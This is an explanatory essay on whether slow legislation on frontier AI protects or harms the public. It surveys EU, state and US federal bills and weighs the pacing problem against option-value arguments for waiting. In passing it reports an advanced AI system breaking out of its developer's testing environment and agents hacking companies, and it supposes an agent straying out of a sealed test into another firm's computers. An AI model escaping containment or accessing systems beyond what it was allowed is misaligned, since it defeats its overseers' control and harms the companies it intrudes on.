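# Whether slow legislation on frontier AI is a safeguard or a failure

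## What legislatures have done about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and search for security flaws, so no single industry's laws cover all its risks. Developers release new models every few months, while legislatures usually take years to pass a law. Some see that gap as a failure that leaves the public exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Others see it as protection against laws that would lock in a mistaken framework or shelter the largest companies from competition.

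A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Government departments write agency rules under powers granted by statute. Courts also make law when they decide cases, and a US president can direct federal agencies by executive order, which the next president can cancel. The dispute centers on statutes because they are slower to make than executive orders and harder to undo.

In the United States, both Congress and the states can legislate on AI. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Congress can preempt state laws whether or not it replaces them with federal duties.

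A frontier AI statute also has to define which models it covers. Most use a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and the choice between them greatly affects how many models a law covers. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

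### Four kinds of slowness

People who argue about slow legislation often mean different things by it. A legislature may let every bill lapse. It may pass a law long after it was first proposed. It may pass a law promptly but delay its effect by a year or more. Or it may deliberately bar itself or others from acting.

Until a legislature passes a law, an outsider cannot tell whether it will act late or never. As of December 2026, either could prove true of Congress.

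The clearest attempt to bar action came in 2025, when the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The moratorium would have preempted the states without creating federal duties for frontier developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can put pressure on states, but it cannot repeal their laws.

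If the moratorium had become law, it would have applied to every state law described below. California's governor signed the first of them less than three months after the Senate vote.

### The European Union and three American states

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act became law in June 2024. Its duties for those models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the Commission's AI Office designates, must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly,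 and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail.

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of existing models. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones proved just as dangerous.

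When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also commissioned an expert report, and a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The law requires developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework that states which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. They must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. It drops the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and makes outside audits optional. Its duties began on 1 January 2026, the usual start date for a California law signed the previous autumn. CSIS gives January 2027, which is when the state's annual reports under the law are due.

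New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The final text uses California's thresholds and also requires a published safety framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 when life is in immediate danger. Legislators removed the mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection that earlier versions included. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

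Illinois approved SB 315 in the first half of 2026. It resembles the California law but adds one large requirement, that developers have third parties evaluate their models. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still at earlier stages in June.

CSIS concludes from this record that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. That fits the history of SB 1047 and RAISE, though Illinois complicates it a little by mandating outside evaluation, which California and New York took out of their bills.

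### Congress from 2023 to 2026

Federal lawmakers in the United States began considering AI regulation early. On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, heard OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, call for a federal agency to license the most capable models. That November John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced an AI accountability bill aimed more at high-stakes uses of AI than at frontier models. The bill reached the Senate calendar on 18 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended (U.S. Senate, 2024). It then lapsed, as unpassed bills do at the end of each two-year Congress. A 2024 bill to create an AI Safety Review Office, which would have overseen frontier models and the chips and rented computing behind them, also lapsed.

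Little then happened on frontier safety until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House responded in June with an executive order setting up voluntary government testing. Two days later, on 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans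 for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the company:

- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks.
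- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- With revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, it must retain a licensed outside organization to judge continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

The bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could have contested either. The bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

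Fast-moving events changed the bill's text. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the deadline for reporting an incident had shrunk from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the July bill. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, remarked that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. The pace then slowed, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no action after the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July.

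In the Senate, Thune and Klobuchar were working on AI legislation again, nearly three years after their first bill. Thune was now majority leader, and Ted Cruz, chairman of the Commerce Committee, had joined them. Their draft would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and would have overridden state AI laws. These terms come from Reuters reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had not published a text.

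Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no vote scheduled on Hawley's safety bill, John Kennedy's shutdown bill or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. By the end of September, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

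Democrats won that election and take control of Congress in January 2027. The proposals that followed were tougher. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced what became the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff added the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws, which reverses the bargain Obernolte and Trahan offered in June.

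MONITOR would require government approval before a release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three. Obernolte has not formally joined it, so SAFE, which has one Republican sponsor, is the only bipartisan bill among them.

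None of these proposals has become law. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. SAFE's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a SAFE Act passed in January 2027 would not be fully in force until the middle of 2028.

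### Elapsed time and model releases

The table counts the general-purpose models that OpenAI released as its newest leading system during each of these intervals. The models included are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The list stops at the end of 2025, so the last two counts are minimums.

| Law | First proposal | First duties on frontier developers | Elapsed | OpenAI models in the interval |
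|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | 7 |
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | 7 |
| California, SB 53 alone | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 5 |
| New York, RAISE | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | at least 4 |
| US federal statute | May 2023 | none by December 2026 | 43 months so far | at least 8 |

GPT-5 came out five days after the European duties began. The three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4) all came out after SB 53 was introduced and before it took effect.

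It is easy to read too much into these counts, because some of the releases were modest revisions, and a law with a compute threshold applies to each new model above it without amendment. But the evidence available to the drafters does go out of date. The Commission's officials were writing in 2021, before any model had exceeded the Act's eventual threshold.

### A test for slowness

Legislative delay counts as a safeguard here only if outcomes are better than they would have been under the faster laws actually on offer, after accounting for the harms people suffer during the wait.

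Suppose that *D* is the harm done while no statute is in force, and *L* is the harm and cost that follow once the later statute applies. Let *F* be the total harm and cost over the same whole period if the faster statute had passed. Waiting was a safeguard if

*D* + *L* < *F*.

The harms compared here include compliance costs, useful products that never appear and competitors that never form, as well as injuries and losses from AI itself. A faster law can therefore turn out worse than a later one if it does damage of its own or prevents very little. A better-drafted later law lowers *L*, but that reduction still has to outweigh *D*.

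Delay must be compared with a law "actually on offer," not with an ideal statute that nobody drafted, as someone who wants speed might prefer, or with the worst law imaginable, as a defender of delay might. SB 1047 is the best American case for the test because it had a final text and needed only the governor's signature. Its main duties would have begun in January 2025, a year before those of SB 53, so *D* is the harm done in California during that year. The Senate draft of September 2026 cannot be tested this way yet because nobody outside the talks has seen what it would require. For the ten-year moratorium, the faster laws were the states' own, and *D* would have included harm done until 2035 unless Congress acted first.

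## The pacing problem

People who call the long wait for an AI statute a failure usually rely on the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law can respond and that the gap does harm. The idea is decades older than frontier AI.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what later writers called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow." Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that authors often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the remedies he proposed. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply and to keep several technical options open. He thought the hardest systems to correct were those made of a few very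 large units that depended on specialized and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its handful of developers and enormous data centers, fits that description fairly well.

Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert emphasized speed in a 2011 book they edited, subtitled *The Pacing Problem*. They argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures sat in gridlock, agencies struggled to update their rules and courts took years to decide cases, leaving some problems under obsolete law and others under hardly any law. Writers on AI policy still cite the book. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines the pacing problem as a "structural inability of legal institutions to keep up" with technological change.

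Authors often mention the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma together, but the two have different implications for how fast to legislate. If the only problem is that law moves slowly, faster legislation would solve it. Collingridge's early difficulty is ignorance of a technology's effects, so legislators who could pass a law overnight would still not know what to put in it.

As an argument against slow legislation on frontier AI, the pacing problem runs like this:

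1. Frontier AI changes faster than legislatures can pass or amend statutes.
2. Those changes create harms, or serious risks, that existing law does not cover.
3. Only new statutes can close these gaps.
4. Slow legislation therefore does harm.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that delay causes harm, the *D* in the test set out earlier, and a bad statute could still cause more.

### How far statutes lag

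Any measure of legal lag depends on its starting date. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts 610 days from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the EU AI Act's entry into force, followed by a two-year rollout. But the Commission had proposed the Act 19 months before the launch. Judged by the proposal date, the legislators were early, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until 32 months after the launch.

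The same paper simulates the effect of a quicker law. Passing the law a year earlier cuts the modeled "social burden" by 64.2%, while halving the rollout to one year cuts it by 30.3%. Early passage appears to matter twice as much as quick implementation mostly because of how the model works. It places the midpoint of the legal response at the date of passage plus half the rollout, so passing the law a year earlier brings the midpoint forward by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year brings it forward by only six months. The simulation also assumes that a longer gap does more harm, and its inputs from the European case are dates, with no count of injuries or losses, so its results are not evidence for that assumption.

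*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is about robots, but it offers a more useful way to measure delay. Liu separates the time before anyone can reliably see a technology's effects, the time institutions then take to respond, and the time before help reaches the people affected. A new enforceable duty or a formal regulatory review counts as a response, but a public statement or a preliminary consultation does not. By this standard, the federal response to Anthropic's Mythos model was arguably still incomplete in December 2026, because the June executive order made testing voluntary and Congress had passed none of its bills.

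Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked experts in mid-2024 whether they expected governments to fall behind. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreement as well as consensus. They invited 203 people and 29 took part, mostly academics, think-tank staff and EU officials. Only two respondents in the first round came from industry, and one in the second. Some 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, "resulting in regulatory gaps," and none rated this unlikely; 86% called it undesirable.

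The question combined two claims, that governments will fall behind and that gaps will follow. An expert who accepted the first but doubted the second could say so only in the comments. In one comment, Respondent 7 called the pacing problem an old argument that is "not universally true," and pointed to EU laws that do not mention particular technologies. The respondent wrote that regulation states the "societal values and expectations that new technologies need to align to," so it need not keep up with each product. Another participant said that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it was rushed.

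Respondent 7 has a point about drafting. A duty to take reasonable care can stay the same for a century while the machines change. But details such as a compute threshold or the list of tests a developer must run quickly become outdated.

Still, the lead sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California frontier AI laws expect AI to advance faster than government can act. Their September 2026 appeal to the AI companies, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), said the pace of advances was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action." This is stronger evidence than the Delphi panel's forecast because the sponsors had every reason to present their own laws as sufficient.

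### A gap in time and a gap in protection

Liu adds that a lag does not imply a regulatory vacuum. When a technology arrives before a statute written for it, there is a gap in protection only if existing law fails to prevent, punish or compensate some harm that the technology causes. Three examples show how much a lag in legislation can differ from a gap in protection.

In 2023 an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, complained that ChatGPT had falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery. In 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its model had falsely placed him in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, discusses both cases in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that courts need no new statute to decide them. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant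 published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, usually by being at least negligent, but not that a human composed the words. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear." An AI company could likewise be liable for a defective design, or for continuing to publish a falsehood after someone had pointed it out. Existing law therefore covers such falsehoods, although victims may still fail to prove fault, as some people defamed by newspapers do.

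Suppose a developer trains a model that can help design a pathogen, and uses it only inside the company. According to the standard summary that Dickinson quotes, American product liability law covers products that were defective "at the time of sale or distribution," and nobody has sold or distributed this model. If it contributed to an injury, the victims might sue for negligence. Before any injury, the people at risk would have no claim and would probably not know the model existed. The missing protections are prevention and disclosure. California's rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which have no obvious counterpart in the law of accidents, fill part of that gap.

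An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, might also break into another company's computers. Bores and colleagues cite recent reports of agents "hacking companies in the real world." If a user ordered the break-in, prosecutors could charge the user under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 federal law against hacking. Dickinson criticizes the law for its breadth, but a central provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization." If the agent strayed out of a test that its developer believed was sealed off, it would be hard to find anyone who intended the access. The injured company could sue for negligence, but its prospects would be less certain. So whether an intrusion exposes a gap in protection depends on what people at the developer knew and intended.

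The second premise is therefore false of AI in general, but plausible for some of the dangers that frontier laws address. Examples of chatbot libel are weak evidence either way on whether a frontier law is needed.

### Dickinson's case against new laws

Dickinson argues more broadly that most new technology resembles the chatbot that libels someone. Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then demand a statute from the legislature. On this account, the general law of accidents, contracts, property and fraud already applies, and judges can adapt it to new facts one dispute at a time. Dickinson concedes that new technology very often calls for some legal innovation, but thinks courts can usually supply it by clarifying how old principles fit.

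Dickinson expects a special statute to do worse for several reasons. Lawmakers do not know enough about how people will use a technology, and much of that knowledge does not exist until people have tried it. They turn for expertise to the companies they mean to regulate. Officials enforce selectively or too cautiously, because they can lose their careers over a visible accident but not over an invention that never appears. The law is also hard to change once it has passed.

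This last reason makes the pacing problem an argument against its usual conclusion. Agencies and legislatures that are slow to make rules are also slow to correct them, and a rule aimed at one form of a technology may be useless by the time it takes effect. Dickinson argues that lawmakers should default to general rules, admit what they cannot know, leave courts to develop the law, and let innovation go ahead "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm."

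Dickinson's oldest historical case is the printing press. The Catholic Church at first welcomed it as a "divine art." After printers spread Luther's criticisms across Europe, the Church required approval for new publications and drew up an index of forbidden books. The English Crown licensed printers and had offenders imprisoned or mutilated. Dickinson finds milder versions of the same fear in an 1899 newspaper warning about "brain-rot" from magazines and in the campaign against comic books in the 1950s, when publishers adopted a restrictive code to avoid government regulation.

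These are good warnings about laws on speech, and they apply to proposals to restrict AI-generated political satire. They are much less relevant to biological weapons, because the Church and the Crown feared what readers would think and wanted to protect their own power.

Elevators are a closer comparison because they could kill people. Dickinson acknowledges that early freight lifts were unreliable, "often with catastrophic consequences." Elisha Otis invented a brake that caught the platform if the rope failed, and demonstrated it in New York in 1854 by standing on a raised platform while an assistant cut the rope. In accident cases, judges applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Legislatures still added detailed statutes, some of them hard to defend. Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators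 before seven in the morning.

But other elevator statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, as Dickinson notes in a footnote. Those sound like sensible laws that spread a proven remedy to builders who might have skipped it. Dickinson gives no accident figures from before and after the statutes, so we cannot tell from this history whether they saved lives. The selection of cases also matters, since it leaves out asbestos and thalidomide, where caution came too late for many victims.

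The comparison is weakest for catastrophes. A falling elevator injures the people inside it. Investigators can find the cause, the owner can usually pay, and the next elevator can be safer. Responding after the harm works well under those conditions. An engineered epidemic might kill more people than any company could compensate, and might leave no clear trail back to a model. This doesn't make such an event likely, but the history of elevator accidents is poor evidence about how to prepare for one.

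Dickinson also overstates how much lawmakers need to know. Dickinson observes that scientists still disagree, after decades of research, about whether moderate drinking is good for people, and concludes that legislators can hardly hope to write wise laws on generative AI. Yet governments forbid drunk driving without having settled that question. Lawmakers might need all the information Dickinson describes to design the best possible policy, but they need far less to require a company to report a serious accident.

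In an earlier essay, *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) accept that "truly novel, systemic risks" may call for targeted, temporary statutes on top of judge-made law. That is a large concession for frontier AI, since the California and New York laws are chiefly about such risks. Which risks qualify, and whether a legislature can keep its statute narrow, remain in dispute.

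In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, technology governance scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reject the advice to wait until the dangers are clear, comparing it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. They argue that not acting is also a decision, because companies and users keep shaping the technology in the meantime. They are right that delay has consequences, but this does not show that acting is better. Courts and existing regulators also keep working while a legislature waits, so the lack of a new statute rarely means a lack of any oversight.

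Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser acknowledge that early lawmakers can fear the wrong thing. When steam trains were new, they recall, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They answer that a legislature can pass a law, watch what happens and amend it. This would avoid much of Dickinson's criticism if laws were easy to amend. But they admit that agreement is hard to reach and that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, so their case for acting early depends on having a good procedure for revising laws.

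### Whether a faster legislature would have helped

It is enough for the argument that a statute would close the gaps better than the alternatives. The claim that only new statutes can close them is too strong. Courts can award damages after an injury, but they do not normally inspect a laboratory or order a company to publish its test results beforehand. To do either, a government usually needs powers that a legislature has granted, whether recently or long ago.

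Other gaps exist because nobody enforces existing law. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the AI Act effective as the technology changed, 67% of respondents gave the highest rating to enforcement resources for the AI Office and national authorities, compared with 33% for a technology-neutral definition of AI and 17% for the Act's system of risk levels. The researchers cite ChatGPT, which in their view broke EU data-protection and copyright law without a response from regulators. Another statute would not have fixed that lack of enforcement. The respondents were not against regulation in general, since they only mildly preferred updating existing laws to writing new ones for AI, and 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

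Legislators have plenty of proposals. Dickinson cites a count of 1,000 AI-related bills in Congress and the states in the first four months of 2025, and Carvão and colleagues find little consensus on which approaches work best. Dickinson and Frazier write that "speed and volume are not virtues." A legislature that simply moved faster would have passed more of these bills, good and bad.

If the EU had quickly adopted the Commission's 2021 proposal as written, the AI Act would have lacked its duties for general-purpose models, and legislators would have had to amend it almost immediately. Congress would also have done little about frontier models by quickly passing the 2023 bill from Thune and Klobuchar, which was not mainly about them.

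A narrower law might have been worth passing quickly. After its May 2023 hearing, Congress could have required the largest developers to report serious incidents and protected employees who disclosed them. Neither measure would have required lawmakers to predict which danger would come first. By the time Mythos appeared, officials would have had up to three years of reports to learn from. Collingridge's dilemma assumes that lawmakers who act early know little, but some laws help them learn. The case for passing those laws quickly is much stronger than it is for a law that prescribes how to build a model.

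Slowing the technology can also close the gap. The state sponsors asked the frontier companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, with outside verification, but insisted that it should not replace government action. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a related idea in *Technology Speed Limits*. They distinguish what people learn by scaling a technology up from what they learn as time passes. Scaling up teaches more but may spread a danger irreversibly, while waiting postpones the benefits. In their model, an adaptive cap on how fast a technology can grow gives the best guarantee against the worst case, even if the regulator does not know how learning will proceed. It is also the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

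Someone would have to enforce a cap like that. The SAFE draft would give federal officials a similar power, but Congress would have to pass it first. Until then, any limit on the pace of US development depends mostly on the companies' agreement.

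## The value of waiting before making a law

Lawmakers who do not know what a technology will do can wait to find out. Whether they should depends on how much they would learn and what would be lost by waiting. Economists call the gain from keeping a decision open until more is known "option value". It can make waiting worthwhile even when acting at once would do more good than harm.

*Option value an introductory guide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a business example. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $600 more than it costs, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the firm waits a year, however, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. It loses the first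 year's sale, and half the time it never builds, yet its expected profit in today's money rises to about $773. Waiting is more profitable because the firm avoids owning a factory that makes $100 widgets.

### Lawmaking as an investment

Parisi, Fon and Ghei applied this reasoning to statutes in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2001), which became a journal article in 2004. A legislature spends resources on making a law now in the hope of later benefits, and it cannot recover them if the law turns out badly. The benefits are uncertain because the rule may not work or circumstances may make it obsolete. The legislature can also choose when to act, and comparing only "this law now" with "no law" ignores that choice.

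In *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, Fagan and Khan summarize four conditions under which lawmakers in this model delay more: the cost of making the law is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of having the rule is rising, and its immediate benefits are small.

Frontier AI easily meets the first condition, because nobody can recover the years spent on hearings and negotiation or the money companies spend on compliance. It partly meets the second. Officials knew much more about AI and hacking in 2026 than in 2023, but each new model also brings abilities that nobody has studied. It probably meets the third too, since a law on dangerous models is worth more when models are more dangerous. That is a reason to want a good law later, but it is a reason against a law now only if the early law would hinder the later one.

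Most of the disagreement is about the fourth condition. If a catastrophe in the next two years is a serious possibility, the immediate benefits of a law that might prevent it are not small.

In the first of two extensions to the model, Parisi and colleagues assume that putting a law into effect itself produces information. This weakens the case for waiting, because a legislature that waits gives up knowledge as well as protection. The legal scholar Listokin (2008), who treats policymaking as a search among uncertain alternatives, argues that learning about a policy indirectly is always inferior to trying it. For example, California would learn more about how often AI developers lose control of their models by requiring them to report such incidents than by commissioning any number of studies.

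The second extension accounts for politicians' own time preferences. A legislator focused on the next election may care little about benefits that arrive after it. Gould and Van Loo (2025) find that members of Congress have this incentive in financial regulation. Preventing a future crisis imposes costs now, the firms that would bear them organize against the bill, and opponents can easily point to uncertainty about the crisis. Gould and Van Loo conclude that Congress tends to pass too few laws to prevent financial crises. A long delay therefore does not show that anyone judged waiting to be worthwhile.

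### A two-period example

A simple example shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose a legislature can choose between two frameworks for regulating AI. One is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right framework is worth +10 in each period it is in force, and the wrong one −6. There are two periods, having no law is worth zero, and the legislature cannot repeal a law.

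If the legislature enacts a framework now, the expected value is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −6) = 2 per period, or 4 over the two periods. If it waits one period, learns which framework is right and enacts that one, it gets nothing in the first period and 10 in the second. Enacting now does more good than harm on average, but waiting is worth two and a half times as much.

The advantage of waiting grows with a longer horizon. Over ten periods, enacting now is worth 20 and waiting one period is worth 90, because a legislature that guesses wrong is stuck with its mistake for all ten. This is the strongest argument for delay, and it depends on the law being permanent, the legislature learning something useful while it waits, and nothing terrible happening in the meantime. The table shows the effect of relaxing these assumptions one at a time.

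| Assumptions | Enact now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 10 |
| 10% risk of a first-period disaster costing 200, which only the right law averts | −6 | −10 |
| A wrong law can be replaced after one period at a cost of 1 | 11.5 | 10 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 4 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability of the disaster. Waiting is worth 10 − 200*p*. Enacting now is worth 4 − 100*p*, because the legislature has an even chance of having picked the law that averts the disaster. Enacting now is better when *p* is above 6%. If the disaster were ten times as bad, a loss of 2,000, the threshold would fall to 0.6%. If even the right law would stop the original disaster only half the time, the threshold would rise to 12%. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about a small probability, or about whether a statute would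 prevent the disaster.

If the legislature can be sure of replacing a bad law, enacting now beats waiting even without a disaster. Enacting now is worth 2 in the first period. In the second, the legislature gets 10 if it guessed right and 9 if it guessed wrong, because switching laws loses 1, so the average is 9.5. The total of 11.5 is more than the 10 from waiting because the legislature learns just as much and has some chance of a good law in the meantime. If it manages to replace a wrong law only with probability *q*, enacting now is worth 4 + 7.5*q*, which is better than waiting only when *q* is above 80%. Estimating *q* requires historical evidence on how often legislatures correct their statutes, which the model does not provide.

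The legislature also has to learn something useful while it waits. If it learns nothing and then picks a framework blindly, waiting is worth 2, half as much as picking blindly at the start. Partial learning may be enough if it raises the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to more than 62.5%. The legislature must then act on what it has learned. If there is only a 40% chance that it will, waiting is worth 4, the same as guessing now.

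The example leaves out a third choice, which is to start with a modest reporting law that is worth only 1, fits with either framework and reveals which is right. The legislature can then enact the right framework in the second period, for a total of 11. That is slightly better than waiting if the legislature would have learned the answer without the reports. If the reports are the only way to learn it, starting with the reporting law is far better than guessing (4) or waiting in ignorance (2).

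### Precise rules and random crises

*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) found that waiting to legislate is worth more when the planned rule is more precise. A precise rule gives people clearer guidance but is more likely to become obsolete. A legislature worried about obsolescence can therefore wait or write a less precise rule, and each option can partly replace the other.

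In the two-period example, suppose a broad duty of care is worth 5 a period whichever framework is right, half the value of the correct detailed law. Enacting it now yields 10 over two periods, the same as waiting for certainty. If it is worth more than 5 a period, enacting it now is better than waiting. But a vague duty may be worth much less, because companies do not know what it requires and courts take years to settle the question.

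In an unfinished draft, Frank Fagan and Urmee Khan model a danger that could arrive at any time. Lawmakers announce when a preventive law will take effect. If the crisis comes before then, people lose everything the model counts as welfare, but if the law is already in force, they keep part of it. If the crisis never comes, the lawmakers have incurred a fixed cost for nothing. In the basic version, delay is beneficial only because later costs weigh less, so lawmakers have a reason to wait even when nobody is learning anything.

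Private citizens can also take precautions, and they choose how much to spend on them after hearing the date. Let *f(w)* be the likelihood that the crisis arrives at time *w*. Once the law is in force, that likelihood falls to (1 − *θ*)*f(w)*, where *θ* is the level of private precaution. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the crisis would come after the law takes effect, a *θ* of 0.3 reduces that chance to 35%.

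Fagan and Khan show that *θ* falls as the law's date moves further away, because people see less point in preparing for a law that will probably arrive after the crisis. The best date is therefore earlier than it would be if precaution did not depend on the law. They write that lawmakers can wait longer where private action matters little.

For frontier AI, most of the important private precautions are up to the developers. A company that expects mandatory testing next year has more reason to hire evaluators and tighten its security now than one that expects Congress to take five years. But Fagan and Khan's model assumes that citizens and lawmakers want the same thing. They leave conflicting interests, which cause most of the difficulty with AI companies, for later work. AI developers earn money from a fast release while other people bear much of the risk, so an approaching deadline might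 also encourage a company to release a system before the rules apply.

### Rinehart's case for waiting

Will Rinehart (2025) makes the option-value argument about AI in *The Value of Waiting*, a February post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He accepts that technology moves faster than law but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from the gap. He argues that when the gap widens with a new technology, the best response is often to wait and see where problems appear. In his view, regulators hold a "regulatory real option" because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve, so the full value of a regulation includes its effect on their future flexibility.

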